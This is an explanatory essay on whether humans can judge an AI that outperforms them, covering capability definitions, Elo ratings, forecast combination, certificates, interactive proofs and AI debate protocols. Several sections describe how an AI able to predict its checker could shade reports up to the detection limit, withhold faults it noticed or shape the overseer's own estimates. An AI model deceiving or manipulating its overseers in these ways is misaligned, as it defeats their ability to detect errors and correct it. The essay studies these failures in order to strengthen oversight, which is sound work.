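# Can people still judge an AI that is better than they are, in one field or in every field?

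## What it means to be better in one field or in every field

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems outperform people in some fields, such as chess, and many of the largest AI companies are trying to build systems that would match or outperform people in nearly all fields. Somebody still has to decide whether to trust the work, and that person may not have been able to do it as well. Philosophy, mathematics and psychology can help answer how well such a person can tell good work from bad, and so can the record from fields where machines overtook people years ago.

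How well people can judge an AI that is better than they are depends largely on how many fields it is better in. The owner of a chess engine, a program that plays chess, may not understand its best moves, but can still judge it by entering it in a tournament and counting its wins. An AI that is better than people at everything, including accounting and persuasion, is harder to judge. Its owner could look at the accounts, but the AI drew them up. The owner could ask for an explanation, but a skilled persuader can produce a convincing one whether or not the work is good. It is unclear what the owner could use in place of tournament wins.

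Laws that require human oversight of AI, and ethical accounts that rely on it, assume that overseers can judge what they oversee. If they can't, a person still approves the system's decisions, but that approval is no longer evidence that the decisions are good.

### Domains and gaps

A *domain* is a field of tasks with a shared standard of success, such as chess, storm forecasting or medical diagnosis. A *capability gap* is the difference in performance between an AI and a specified group of people on the tasks in a domain. An AI has *narrow superiority* if it outperforms people in some domains but not in others. The standard example is AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, which *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) describes as superhuman at Go and not competent at anything else.

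*General superiority*, or an absolute gap, means that the AI outperforms all people in every domain. One of those domains is judging work, which is why people would have trouble judging such an AI.

The best-known description of such a system comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* uses the word for an intellect that performs far better than people "in virtually all domains of interest". His earlier *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) defined it more concretely as an intellect that far surpasses even the most gifted people in nearly all fields, from science to social skills and wisdom. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but they are not intellects, and they do much worse than a single brain at many tasks, such as holding a real-time conversation.

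These definitions have to be broad. Computers have long outperformed people in narrow domains from arithmetic to chess, as the computer scientist Wilks (2019) pointed out in a lecture on Bostrom's work, so a definition without "many domains" would include some ordinary machines. But Bostrom's "virtually all" is weaker than "all", and the difference could be decisive for whether people can judge the AI. An AI that is better in virtually all domains may still be worse than people in one or two, and one might be enough to judge from, if it is the right one. General superiority in the strict sense leaves no such domain.

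It is hard to define superhuman AI without relying on human judges, as one formal definition shows. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), a game theory paper, calls an AI superhuman if it outperforms a representative rational human player in at least one game and that player never outperforms it in any. The paper also requires that human experts not judge the AI's strategy to be below average in any game. It relies on expert opinion because "superhuman" has no obvious meaning in games where one side's gain is not simply the other's loss. This is a problem if the experts' ability to judge the AI is itself in doubt.

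Dividing AI systems into narrow and general also hides differences in how general they are. *Levels of AGI*, a framework by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, uses only these two categories for breadth (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a system with human ability across most cognitive tasks). According to the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised that choice and proposed five degrees of generality instead. The finer scale seems better for describing existing systems, but the two extremes are still the useful cases for reasoning about whether people can judge an AI, provided that "narrow" is understood to cover a wide range. An AI that is ahead of people in ninety-nine domains out of a hundred has narrow superiority on this definition, and whether people can judge its work in those ninety-nine depends on whether the hundredth has any bearing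 on that work.

### The ladder from infrahuman to optimal

People have used an older set of terms to compare ability within a single field. Arbital, an online encyclopedia with many articles on AI risk, describes the levels in its entry *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal*, with examples from board games.

| Level | Performance relative to people | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly infrahuman | Can do nothing in the domain that they cannot | Computer chess in 1966, against a master |
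| Infrahuman | Clearly weaker, with some surprising moves | Computer chess in 1986, against a master |
| Par-human | Wins some, loses some | Chess on a home computer in 1991, against a strong amateur |
| High-human | As good as exceptionally competent people | Computer chess just before 1996 |
| Superhuman | Always wins | Computer chess in 2006 |
| Efficient | Human advice no longer improves its play | Computer chess in about 2016 |
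| Strongly superhuman | Far ahead, sometimes in ways that baffle experts | Computer Go in 2017, first signs |
| Optimal | Perfect; no better play exists | Computer checkers in 2007 |

The date for efficiency is uncertain because it is based on an impression that teams of a human and an engine had begun to lose to engines playing alone. The entry includes a request for a better citation.

The levels do not always come in this order. People can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly with a little practice, so optimal play there is not superhuman. An AI can also be strongly superhuman and still fall short of efficiency. It would beat a human master nearly every time, but in a rich domain it may have odd weak spots where the master can see that its move is wrong and correct it.

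Arbital also advises against the term "human-level", because it suggests a machine with a human balance of abilities, about as good as a person at both conversation and arithmetic. No machine seems likely to have that balance.

A companion entry, Arbital's *Superintelligent*, defines general superiority using these levels. A superintelligence is either strongly superhuman or at least optimal in every cognitive domain. The definition includes "optimal" because of games like tic-tac-toe, where even a superintelligence can only draw against a competent person. "Outperforms all people in every domain" needs the same exception, since an AI can only tie with people where they already perform perfectly.

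### Better at what, than whom, and at what cost

The word "superhuman" is incomplete until somebody fills in the tasks, the people and the cost.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that a claim of superior performance is only as general as the set of tasks behind it, and that the party making the claim usually chooses the set. That party can also widen or narrow the set afterwards. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) tries to take this choice away from the party making the claim. It divides cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition, and calls for a range of tasks in each that developers have not seen in advance. It also calls for an independent party to audit both the tasks and the results. Each faculty would get its own score, so a high score for memory could not hide a low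 one for social cognition.

The choice of people to compare against matters at least as much. *Levels of AGI* grades a system by the share of people it outperforms: more than 50 percent for "competent", 90 for "expert", 99 for "virtuoso" and everyone for "superhuman". If all people are counted, an AI that reads chest X-rays worse than every radiologist but better than everyone else outperforms over 99 percent of humanity, because far fewer than one person in a hundred is a radiologist. Burnell and colleagues propose comparing systems with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. They add that even a system at the 99th percentile of that sample in all ten faculties would need further scrutiny, because no practical sample covers the full range of what people can do.

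At the other extreme, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) compares the AI with all of humanity, organised. It requires a system to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years. The experts have only the technology of 2010. Without a limit of this kind, people could "win" at any task by building a superintelligence and giving it the task. This bar is far higher than beating every individual, because an AI could outperform each person in a domain and still lose to a research field that pools its knowledge and works on a problem for years.

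For oversight, the relevant comparison is between the AI and the people who will judge it. One doctor on a night shift may be much worse at diagnosis than an AI system whose errors the whole profession could find within a year.

How much time and money a system uses is the easiest of the three to leave out. In late 2024 OpenAI's o3 model scored above the average online worker on a set of visual puzzles, but it cost about $3,000 a puzzle, compared with about $5 for a person. Burnell and colleagues want evaluators to measure response speed separately from ability, since a system that fixes a software bug in a minute is much more useful than one that takes six hours. Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence partly by speed, saying it would do the experts' work perhaps ten times faster, or more. Speed also matters for judging, because if an AI writes in a minute what a competent person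 needs a day to check, most of the output will go unread, however good the person's judgement is.

### Putting a number on the gap

In games there is a standard way to measure a capability gap. The *Elo rating*, named after the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo, is a score of playing strength in which the difference between two ratings predicts the expected result. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. If *d* is a player's own rating minus the opponent's, then

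expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

Equal players have *d* = 0 and expect half the points. A lead of 100 rating points gives an expected score of 64 percent, and a lead of 200 gives 76 percent. For a player 400 points behind, *d* is −400, the power of ten is 10, and the expected score is 1/11, or about one point in eleven games, which might be one win or two draws. At 800 points behind, the power of ten is 100 and the expected score is 1/101. Each further 400 points multiplies the odds against the weaker player by ten.

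After each chess game, the loser gives up rating points to the winner, and more of them if the result was an upset, so ratings drift towards values that fit the results. Someone who has never played chess could rate the strongest engine in the world from a list of results, without understanding any of the moves.

The method has limits that also apply to other measured results. Ratings are comparable only within the pool of players who produced them, so a 400-point lead in chess has no meaning in storm forecasting. The formula is also an approximation, and later statistical tests showed that weaker players win somewhat more often than Elo's original version predicted. Very large gaps are hard to measure directly. Over a hundred games, a player's expected score is about one point when 800 points behind and a tenth of a point when 1,200 behind, so a score of zero would be unsurprising for either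 gap. Raters get round this by using opponents of intermediate strength, each of whom plays those just above and just below.

Above all, Elo requires rules that determine who won, which exist for chess but not for arguments, business plans or moral advice.

### Producing work and judging it

*Evaluative competence* is the ability to tell good work from bad, whether or not one could produce the good work. People can have this ability even when they are far worse at the work than whoever they are judging. For example, a homeowner who could never lay a roof can tell when a roof leaks.

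*Relative Superintelligence* (Pesce, 2026) discusses two limits that users of AI run into, both named by the software engineer Steve Yegge. At the "demand horizon", even the hardest problem a user can bring is too easy to show a difference between two models. This limit is harmless, and a harder problem removes it. Beyond the "discernment horizon", which depends on the hardest answer the user can judge, the user cannot tell whether the model is right.

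Yegge concludes from this that "Superhuman means unverifiable", and Pesce endorses the slogan. It is false as a general rule. Computer chess has been superhuman for decades, yet anyone who knows the rules can verify a checkmate. The slogan holds only where the gap between AI and people has grown in judging work as well as in producing it, and how often that happens has to be checked domain by domain. Pesce distinguishes relative superintelligence (in one domain) from actual superintelligence (in all domains), and the slogan is most likely to be true of the latter.

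A person has *comparative competence* in a matter if they judge it better than the AI does, and *sufficient competence* if they judge it well enough to catch the errors that matter without taking the AI's word. A pharmacist may be worse at diagnosis than the doctor who wrote a prescription and can still stop a dose that is ten times too high. General superiority rules out comparative competence by definition. Whether it also rules out sufficient competence is a separate question, but people often conflate the two when they argue about superhuman AI.

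European law requires something close to sufficient competence. Article 14 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's text of July 2026, obliges providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article doesn't require them to be better than the system at its task, but they do have to recognise when it has gone wrong.

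Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, treat the ability to detect failures as the fundamental requirement of oversight. Further review helps when reviewers miss mistakes because people are fallible, but not when the reviewers all lack the understanding needed to recognize a given kind of failure. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* similarly argues that the AI Act largely assumes a stable relationship between human competence and machine capability. Even if a regulation guarantees that a person is able to intervene, that person may not be able to tell when to do so.

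### Where a person might judge from

A *vantage point* is a source of evidence about an AI's work that does not require matching the AI's skill at that work. Four come up again and again:

- *Outcome metrics* are measured results, such as games won or storms correctly forecast, that show how well a task went without anyone following the method.
- *Adjacent expertise* is skill in a neighbouring field that helps a person assess work in a field he or she has not mastered.
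- A *certificate* is a piece of evidence supplied with an answer that makes the answer cheap to check, as the factors of a large number do when someone multiplies them.
- *Knowledge of one's own condition* is what a person can tell about his or her own pain, health or interests.

When an AI is better than people in only one field, they can often still use at least one of the four ways of judging it, but they have to find out which one and how far to trust it. An AI that is better in every field is also better than people at interpreting results, at the neighbouring fields and at checking answers. Those who think people could still judge such an AI usually point to people's judgement of harm to themselves.

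## The argument that an AI better at everything leaves people nothing to judge by

There is a short argument that people would have no vantage point at all on an AI with general superiority. It has no single author, but parts of it are common in writing about superintelligence. Written out in full, it has five steps:

1. The AI outperforms every person in every domain.
2. Judging work is a domain, so the AI is better than any person at judging work, including its own.
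3. Whatever a person could notice about the AI's work, the AI has therefore already noticed and allowed for.
4. A verdict based only on things the AI has already allowed for gives nobody a reason to think better or worse of the work.
5. So a human verdict on the AI's work adds nothing.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom drew the milder conclusion that people should defer to such a system's opinions whenever feasible, because its beliefs would probably be more accurate than theirs on most topics. This allows for exceptions, which the five steps do not. Step 3 is the weakest, because a better judge has not necessarily noticed everything that a worse one has. Step 4 also fails, because it depends on the AI honestly reporting what it has noticed.

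### Whether an AI could be better at everything

Some critics doubt that any AI could get very far ahead of people, because the world is too unpredictable. Noise builds up over time, and forecasting further ahead can require exponentially more measurements, as it does with the weather. Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, accepts that these limits are real but points out that people may be nowhere near them. The limits also would not help people judge an AI much. If neither the AI nor the person can forecast the weather for a given day two years from now, the person has no advantage to judge from.

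Poor feedback is a more serious difficulty for step 1. Sotala reproduces Shanteau's 1992 comparison of professions, in which weather forecasters, chess masters and livestock judges perform well, while parole officers, clinical psychologists and stock brokers perform badly. Much of the difference comes from feedback. A weather forecaster does the same task every day and soon finds out whether the forecast was right. An AI that learned to make parole decisions would have the same trouble getting feedback as parole officers do. It might still outperform them, since they perform badly, but that would be hard to show.

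Step 2 treats judging as a domain, which requires a shared standard of success. Judging chess moves has one, but it is less clear what standard, other than the person's own verdict, there would be for judging whether somebody enjoyed a holiday. This is one reason self-knowledge is the usual candidate for an exception.

### Errors that nobody can predict

Step 3 requires a property that Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* calls *efficiency*. An AI is efficient relative to a person, within a domain, if it makes no error that the person could systematically predict. Efficiency has one form for estimates and another for choices.

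*Epistemic efficiency* means that a person cannot predict the direction in which the AI's estimates will be wrong. Even a superintelligence would not know exactly how many hydrogen atoms a star contains, but a person should not expect its estimate to be 10 percent too high. The AI would also have any reasoning that led the person to expect this, and would already have corrected its estimate.

The closest familiar case is the price of a heavily traded share. Prices can be wrong, and sometimes they fall sharply, but people cannot reliably predict those falls. Someone who claims they can repeatedly forecast 10 percent monthly changes in the share prices of large American companies is almost certainly mistaken. One commenter on the Arbital entry described playing a trading game against much better players. The commenter might win a particular bet because the market price was wrong, but was sure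 to lose on average by betting at all. An efficient estimate can be far off, as long as the person judging it cannot tell in which direction.

An AI has *instrumental efficiency* relative to a person if its strategy always does at least as well, by its own preferences, as the best strategy the person can think of. The usual example is a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. If someone predicts that it will follow a certain plan, and anyone can see another plan that would produce more paperclips, the prediction is probably wrong. Share prices don't illustrate this kind of efficiency, because markets set prices rather than choose between strategies, and nobody knows how to pay a market to design something like a nuclear power plant.

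Chess programs are a better comparison. Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* compares a program from 1985 with one from 2015. A person might notice that the 1985 program moved its queen more often than it needed to, but an ordinary player will find no such habit in the 2015 program. When the newer program makes a move that looks bad, the player should conclude that the move is better than it looks, or that the move he or she preferred is worse. The player therefore cannot find fault with the program by studying its moves. Step 3 would put everyone in the same position with a superior AI.

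Efficiency depends on the player and the player's tools, though. According to Arbital, an ordinary person should treat a modern chess program as instrumentally efficient, but a grandmaster with hours to think need not. The comparison with the 2015 program is explicitly about a player without machine assistance. With a second engine of similar strength, the same player can often find the first one's mistakes.

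A system can also outperform people without being efficient. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* gives the example of Boeing, which can probably design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could. Yet outsiders can often see a better strategy than the one a corporation is following, and its share price commonly rises when it dismisses a chief executive whom investors had long considered a mistake. Corporations are not better than people at everything, so they don't show whether people could judge an AI that is. But the same thing can happen within a single domain, as when people found a predictable weakness in a Go program that was far stronger than they were.

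### A short proof, and what it assumes

Another commenter on Arbital's efficiency entry offers a proof that a superintelligence would be efficient at every task. It has two assumptions:

- An AI will not knowingly be biased. If it knew about a bias, it would correct it.
- Predicting the errors that remain in one's own predictions is a task, and a superintelligence is by definition better than people at it.

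Suppose that a person could predict some remaining error in the AI's work. By the second assumption, the AI could predict it too. By the first, it would already have corrected the error, so the error would not be there. (The comment ends with the word "efficient" where the proof needs "inefficient", evidently a slip.)

It is reasonable to assume that an AI corrects its known biases in the estimates it uses itself, although looking for biases takes effort. An AI that makes millions of estimates a day may not examine each one closely, while a person who cares about one of them could spend a week on it. The assumption is much less safe for the estimates an AI reports. A company could train a sales assistant to overstate the battery life of its phones, even though the assistant might have an accurate figure.

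The assumption about predicting errors is ambiguous. "Better" normally means better on average, and the proof fails under that meaning because an AI that is better on average at predicting its own errors may still miss a few that a person would catch. The proof succeeds if "better" means that the AI can predict every error that any person can predict, but then the assumption nearly restates the conclusion.

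Ordinary tests cannot show that an AI is better in the stronger sense. They compare the AI's answers with those of people working alone, but an overseer has both the AI's answer and their own knowledge. An AI can be much more accurate than a person working alone and still be less accurate than the same person after seeing its answer.

### How a worse judge can improve on a better one

Suppose an AI and a person estimate the same quantity, such as tomorrow's rainfall, and neither tends to guess too high or too low. Let *a* be the standard deviation of the AI's errors, which measures their typical size, and let *h* be the standard deviation of the person's. Let *r* be the correlation between the two sets of errors, which is 0 if they have no linear relationship and 1 if they rise and fall together in exact proportion.

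Now combine the estimates, with weight *w* on the person's and 1 − *w* on the AI's. The variance of the combined error, which is its average squared size, is

(1 − *w*)²*a*² + *w*²*h*² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)·*r*·*a*·*h*

To find the weight that makes this as small as possible, take the derivative with respect to *w* and set it to zero. The result is

*w* = (*a*² − *r*·*a*·*h*) / (*a*² + *h*² − 2*r*·*a*·*h*)

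The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) traces the method to work by Bates and Granger in 1969. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) states that the method assumes unbiased forecasts, weights that add up to one, and a loss that grows with the square of the error.

If a person's errors are typically three times as large as the AI's, so that *a* = 1 and *h* = 3, and the errors are uncorrelated, the best weight on the person's estimate is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. Combining the estimates this way lowers the error variance from the AI's 1 to 0.9, so the combination is better than the AI alone even though the person is a much worse judge. The AI is not efficient relative to a person who has seen both estimates, because when the person's figure is higher than the AI's, the AI's is too low on average by a tenth of the difference.

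The result changes with the correlation:

| Correlation of errors (*r*) | Best weight on the person | Error variance (AI alone = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 1/6 | 0.06 | 0.97 |
| 1/3 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2/3 | −0.17 | 0.83 |

At a correlation of 1/3, the person's estimate can't improve the AI's forecast. This happens whenever *r* equals *a*/*h*, because the person's estimate is then statistically like a copy of the AI's with random noise added. A worse judge is useless only when the better judge already has all of the worse judge's information.

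At higher correlations the person's estimate becomes useful again, but with a negative weight. The person overreacts to the same misleading evidence that affected the AI, so the best correction moves the AI's estimate away from the person's.

Step 3 therefore does not follow from steps 1 and 2, if "better" means better on average. But the person's estimate may add very little. If the person's errors are ten times as large as the AI's and uncorrelated with them, the best weight is about 0.01 and the variance falls by only 1 percent. People can also easily make the result worse by giving their own estimate too much weight. In the example with *h* = 3 and no correlation, any weight above 0.2 makes the result worse than the AI's own estimate, and weighting the two equally raises the variance to 2.5. Choosing the weight well requires knowing roughly how accurate both judges are and how correlated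 their errors are, which is hard to find out in a field without clear results.

*Forecast combinations* describes work showing that the best weights also depend strongly on how much worse some errors are than others. Overseers often face such a difference, since missing a dangerous fault may be far worse than raising a false alarm.

A defender of the argument could reply that the AI should ask the person for an estimate and combine it with its own, probably with better weights than the person would choose. Any further verdict from the person would then add nothing. This is a good reply, but it makes step 3 true only after the person has contributed. Even a very skilled doctor needs a new patient to say where it hurts, and the patient can do that without being any good at diagnosis.

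### The dispute over "smarter in every way"

An AI might be far better than people without being efficient, and two commenters on Arbital's entry disagreed about how much the stricter condition matters. The entry says that corporations are not superintelligences, since they are not efficient, and the first commenter thought it overemphasized efficiency.

That commenter read epistemic efficiency as roughly "smarter in every way", and said people usually talk about AI systems that are smarter than humans in *some* ways. The commenter thought that neither the safety problem nor an AI's economic value changes in kind when the AI becomes smarter in every way. Almost none of the effects that people discuss require an AI to be smarter in every way, though that would be enough to produce many of them.

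The commenter even thought the assumption made the safety problem easier, and was willing to start by assuming an AI that is efficient relative to an average college graduate. One possible reason is that such an AI would have no gaps in its understanding of people that an ordinary person could spot. Another comment on the page makes a related point about films, in which machines fail because they cannot understand love or self-sacrifice, a problem an efficient AI would not have.

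The reply defended efficiency as a very plausible result of enough cognitive power, with precedents in market prices and game-playing programs. Efficiency is also a quick answer to people who predict that a highly capable AI will make some mistake they can already see. The reply acknowledged that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than the conclusion needs. But it went too far in claiming that an AI must be efficient at chess to play superhuman chess, since the entry itself describes chess programs that are superhuman but not efficient.

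On safety in general, the first commenter has the better case. According to Arbital's own entry on superintelligence, many or most problems in AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) are likely to appear before an AI reaches that level. But the commenter made an exception for how hard it is for people to do anything useful, where efficiency is a fundamental threshold, and judging an AI's work is one of those useful things. According to Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, definitions like this one are meant to predict which cognitive thresholds lead to which real-world abilities. Efficiency meets that standard for human judgement, even if it matters less for other safety questions.

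### Checking an AI without taking its word

Step 4, like the arithmetic so far, depends on both judges reporting honestly. If the AI notices a fault but doesn't report it, a person who finds the fault has learned something important, even though the AI knew it first.

Neither form of efficiency guarantees honesty or good intentions. Epistemic efficiency describes the estimates that an AI uses, which may differ from the ones it reports. Instrumental efficiency describes success by the AI's own preferences, which may differ from everyone else's. A paperclip maximiser that plans to melt down all the cars in a town may be right about how to get paperclips, but the residents can object without knowing anything about how paperclips are made.

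An overseer therefore needs a check that does not depend on trusting the AI, and a person can sometimes provide one even after losing comparative competence completely. Suppose the errors are normally distributed in the case where the person's estimate was worthless, with *a* = 1, *h* = 3 and *r* = 1/3. The difference between the two honest estimates then has a standard deviation of about 2.8. The person rejects any report more than 8.5, or three standard deviations, from their own estimate.

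If the AI is honest, the person wrongly rejects about 0.3 percent of its reports. If the AI secretly adds 15 to its estimate, the person rejects about 99 percent of its reports. If it adds only 3, the person rejects fewer than 3 percent. So a person who cannot improve on the AI's honest estimates can still catch large lies, but misses nearly all the small ones. Whether the person is competent enough to judge the AI depends on how much damage the small lies would do.

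The best reply is that an AI able to predict the checker can produce work that passes the check. In this example, an AI that knew the person's estimate in advance could report anything within 8.5 of it. The check still limits how far the AI can lie, but the AI can reach that limit every time. If the person's estimate were 3 too high, the AI could overstate the true figure by up to 11.5 without being rejected.

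The limit disappears if the AI can also influence the person. A comment in the online discussion *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”* points out that speaking to someone is a way of acting. If a system can predict how people will react to its words, then finding the best answer comes to include finding the best way to report it. Such an AI could change the person's own estimate before the person compared it with the AI's, and the comparison would no longer be an independent check. People can guard against some of this by writing down their estimate before they see the AI's report, but not if the AI has already shaped what they know about the subject.

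An AI cannot predict everything, however. Arbital compares an efficient AI to a time machine that looks ahead to see which output works best, but notes that a real superintelligence would be less powerful. The time machine could produce a 4096-bit encryption key at once, because it would see which key worked. A real AI also could not count on knowing the result of a coin toss made after it hands over its work. A checker who chooses at random which pages to inspect can therefore keep that choice secret even from a much more capable AI.

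Random inspection only helps if the checker can recognise a fault in the work being inspected. An AI that can predict the checker may be able to find bad work that looks good even on close inspection, if such work exists, and then the reply succeeds. But the AI gains nothing by predicting the checker when only good work can pass the check, as with some mathematical proofs.

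## What a weaker checker can verify: results from mathematics

Finding two smaller whole numbers whose product is 8,051 can take many trial divisions by hand. Anyone given 83 and 97 can confirm the answer with one multiplication, so the pair is called a certificate for it. Nobody has published a method that would let an ordinary computer find the factors of a well-chosen 600-digit number in a reasonable time, but such a computer can multiply them in a fraction of a second.

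The person who multiplies the factors doesn't need to know how the finder got them or whether the finder is honest. No AI, however clever, can supply a wrong pair that passes, because no wrong pair multiplies to 8,051. The subject doesn't matter either. A completed sudoku and a delivery route under 500 kilometres can both take hours to find and minutes to check. The guarantee doesn't require finding to be hard, so multiplication would still be a sound check if somebody discovered a fast way to factor numbers.

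A certificate may prove only one of the two answers to a yes-or-no question. Factors prove that a number is not prime, but a failure to supply factors does not prove that it is prime. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every true "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time without a certificate.

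### Proof by questioning

A prover can also convince a checker by answering questions. Suppose a colour-blind person holds a red ball and a green ball, which look identical to them, and an AI with a camera claims to see a difference. The person hides the balls, tosses a coin out of the camera's view, and swaps the balls if it lands heads. The person then shows the balls again and asks the AI whether the balls were swapped.

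An AI that sees a difference can answer correctly every time, while an AI that sees none has to guess. Its chance of guessing right in all *k* rounds is (1/2)^*k*, which is 1 in 1,048,576 for 20 rounds. After 20 correct answers, the person has very good reason to believe that the balls differ, even though they still look the same to the person. The person has not learned *how* they differ, since the AI may have relied on a scratch rather than the colour.

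The AI's intelligence does not affect these odds as long as the coin flips stay secret. A mirror behind the person would ruin the test. Choosing when to swap the balls without flipping a coin would also ruin it, because people are bad at behaving randomly. An AI that predicted the person's choice nine times in ten would have a 0.9^20, or about 12 percent, chance of passing 20 rounds without seeing any difference between the balls.

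Exchanges like this are called *interactive proofs*. An honest prover can convince the checker of a true claim, and no prover, however powerful, can convince the checker of a false one except with a small probability. The best-known theorem about them is IP = PSPACE, which the computer scientist Adi Shamir published in 1992. IP is the class of questions that have interactive proofs with a polynomial-time checker. PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can answer with polynomial memory, even if it needs an astronomical amount of time. The theorem means that a checker with little time can verify the answer to any question that a computer with a modest memory could eventually settle. For example, a checker who is bad at a board game with a limited number of turns could still verify who would win if both sides played perfectly.

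The theorem applies only to questions with an exact mathematical definition. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that it becomes false when the computation can consult a black box, something that returns answers but whose workings nobody can inspect. Human judgement is such a black box. The usual proof turns the whole computation into algebra and has the checker test the algebra at random points. This doesn't work when the computation depends on, for example, a lawyer's opinion of a contract clause, because nobody has a formula for that opinion.

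Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, recovered part of the result for robust computations, whose output stays the same if a small fraction of the judgements are wrong. If a false output requires at least 1 percent of the judgements to be wrong, a checker who tests 500 of them at random has a less than 1 percent chance of missing all the wrong ones. The full protocol also makes the prover show that it asked the right questions. Random testing is not enough when the output depends on every judgement, because the checker would then have to test them all. Chen and colleagues think it is natural to demand robustness where people are the judges, since people make mistakes and a conclusion that a few mistakes could overturn does not mean much.

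### Debate

Another way to bring in human judgement is to have two AIs debate. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a game in which both AIs answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which AI gave the most true and useful information. One AI's win is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors.

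They use the counting of primes to show how much more this lets a judge check. There are 78,498 primes below one million. Suppose one of the AIs, Alice, claims there are 78,499. The rules require her to split her total into the primes below 500,000 and the rest, for which the true figures are 41,538 and 36,960. Her two figures must add up to 78,499, so at least one is wrong, and the other AI, Bob, points to a wrong one. Alice then has to split that range in half, and so on. After about 20 halvings the dispute concerns a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. With some addition and one primality test, the judge has caught an error of one in a count that would be tedious to do by hand.

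To measure the gain in general, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time program. Alone, the program can answer questions in P. With one AI to supply certificates, it can settle questions in NP. Each further turn of debate extends that range, and with polynomially many turns the program can settle any question in PSPACE if both sides play perfectly. A single prover in an interactive proof also reaches PSPACE, but the result for debate still holds when the computation consults human judgement.

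All this depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues offered that as a claim to test in each setting, and with human judges and ordinary language it has to be tested by experiment. In the prime-counting game, the claim holds only if Bob can count primes too. Chen and colleagues doubt that debate's assumptions are realistic, since it needs two equally able AIs, at least one of them truthful.

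The 2018 theorem also puts no limit on how much computing the debaters do, so telling the truth might take more computing power than an honest AI has. Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced doubly-efficient debate, in which the honest side can always win in polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited time. The number of human judgements is also fixed, so a person checking a contract would read the same few sentences' worth of text whether it had ten pages or 1,000. For this to work, the debaters must be able to write out all their reasoning in steps that people could check, given enough time.

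The judge may need to read very little. In a method called cross-examination, Alice writes down every step of a computation and Bob points to one that he says is wrong. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues proved in *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) that if the computation has *s* simple yes-or-no steps, the judge needs to read at most log₂(*s*) + 3 bits. For 1,048,576 steps that is 23 bits: 20 to identify the step Bob chose, one for Alice's result at that step, and two for the step's inputs.

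Writing out every step takes a lot of work, though, and debates that break a claim into parts as they go have a serious weakness. Suppose Alice claims a 600-digit number is prime. She divides the possible factors into a million ranges and asserts that each range contains none. Bob runs a quick test that shows the number is not prime but doesn't reveal its factors. He knows that at least one of the million assertions is false, but can't say which without factoring the number. Alice may not know either. This is the *obfuscated arguments problem*, and it has turned up in experiments as well as in theory. In this example Bob could show the judge the quick test, but many questions have no such test.

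Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) dealt with the problem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* by changing who has to find the flaw. Alice still breaks the claim into parts, but Bob only gives each part a probability. Alice must then choose one of Bob's probabilities and argue that it is too high or too low. If there is a flaw that neither of them can locate, Bob can give every part a low probability, and Alice loses, correctly, because she can't show that any one of them is unreasonable.

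The protocol also rejects some correct arguments. If an argument needs all of 1,000 independent steps to be true, lowering the probability of each step from 100 to 99.9 percent lowers the probability of the conclusion from 100 to 37 percent. The protocol cannot distinguish correct arguments this sensitive to small changes from false ones, so it rejects both. An honest prover has to find a less sensitive argument, and for some true claims it may be unable to find one efficiently.

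An earlier version of the 2025 paper defined this kind of delicacy wrongly, which made its main theorem incorrect. Three researchers who are now among the paper's authors found and fixed the error.

### Checking language models one claim at a time

Researchers have started to apply these ideas to existing language models. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) wanted to rank models on mathematics problems that people would struggle to mark. They relied on *witnesses*, which show that an answer is wrong and which a person can check by reading only a small part of the answer. A witness can be a counterexample or a slip in one line of algebra.

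Eight models wrote 352 questions in total, and each model tried to answer the others' questions. The model that wrote a question then looked for errors in the answers. Other models judged the claimed errors, and people with at least a master's degree in mathematics or computer science decided the cases where those models disagreed. The human judging took about 90 hours. The final ranking was similar to the models' ranking in established mathematics competitions. It hardly changed when GPT-3.5, the worst of the eight at answering the questions, replaced the human judges. A judge can apparently rule on a specific error without being able to solve the problem.

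Marro and colleagues acknowledge that a confirmed witness proves an answer wrong, but a wrong answer can survive if no witness against it is found. In about 4 percent of pairs of surviving answers to the same question, the two answers contradicted each other, so at least one of them was wrong. For pairs from the strongest models, the figure was at most 0.4 percent. That is encouraging, although strong models might also agree because they make the same mistake.

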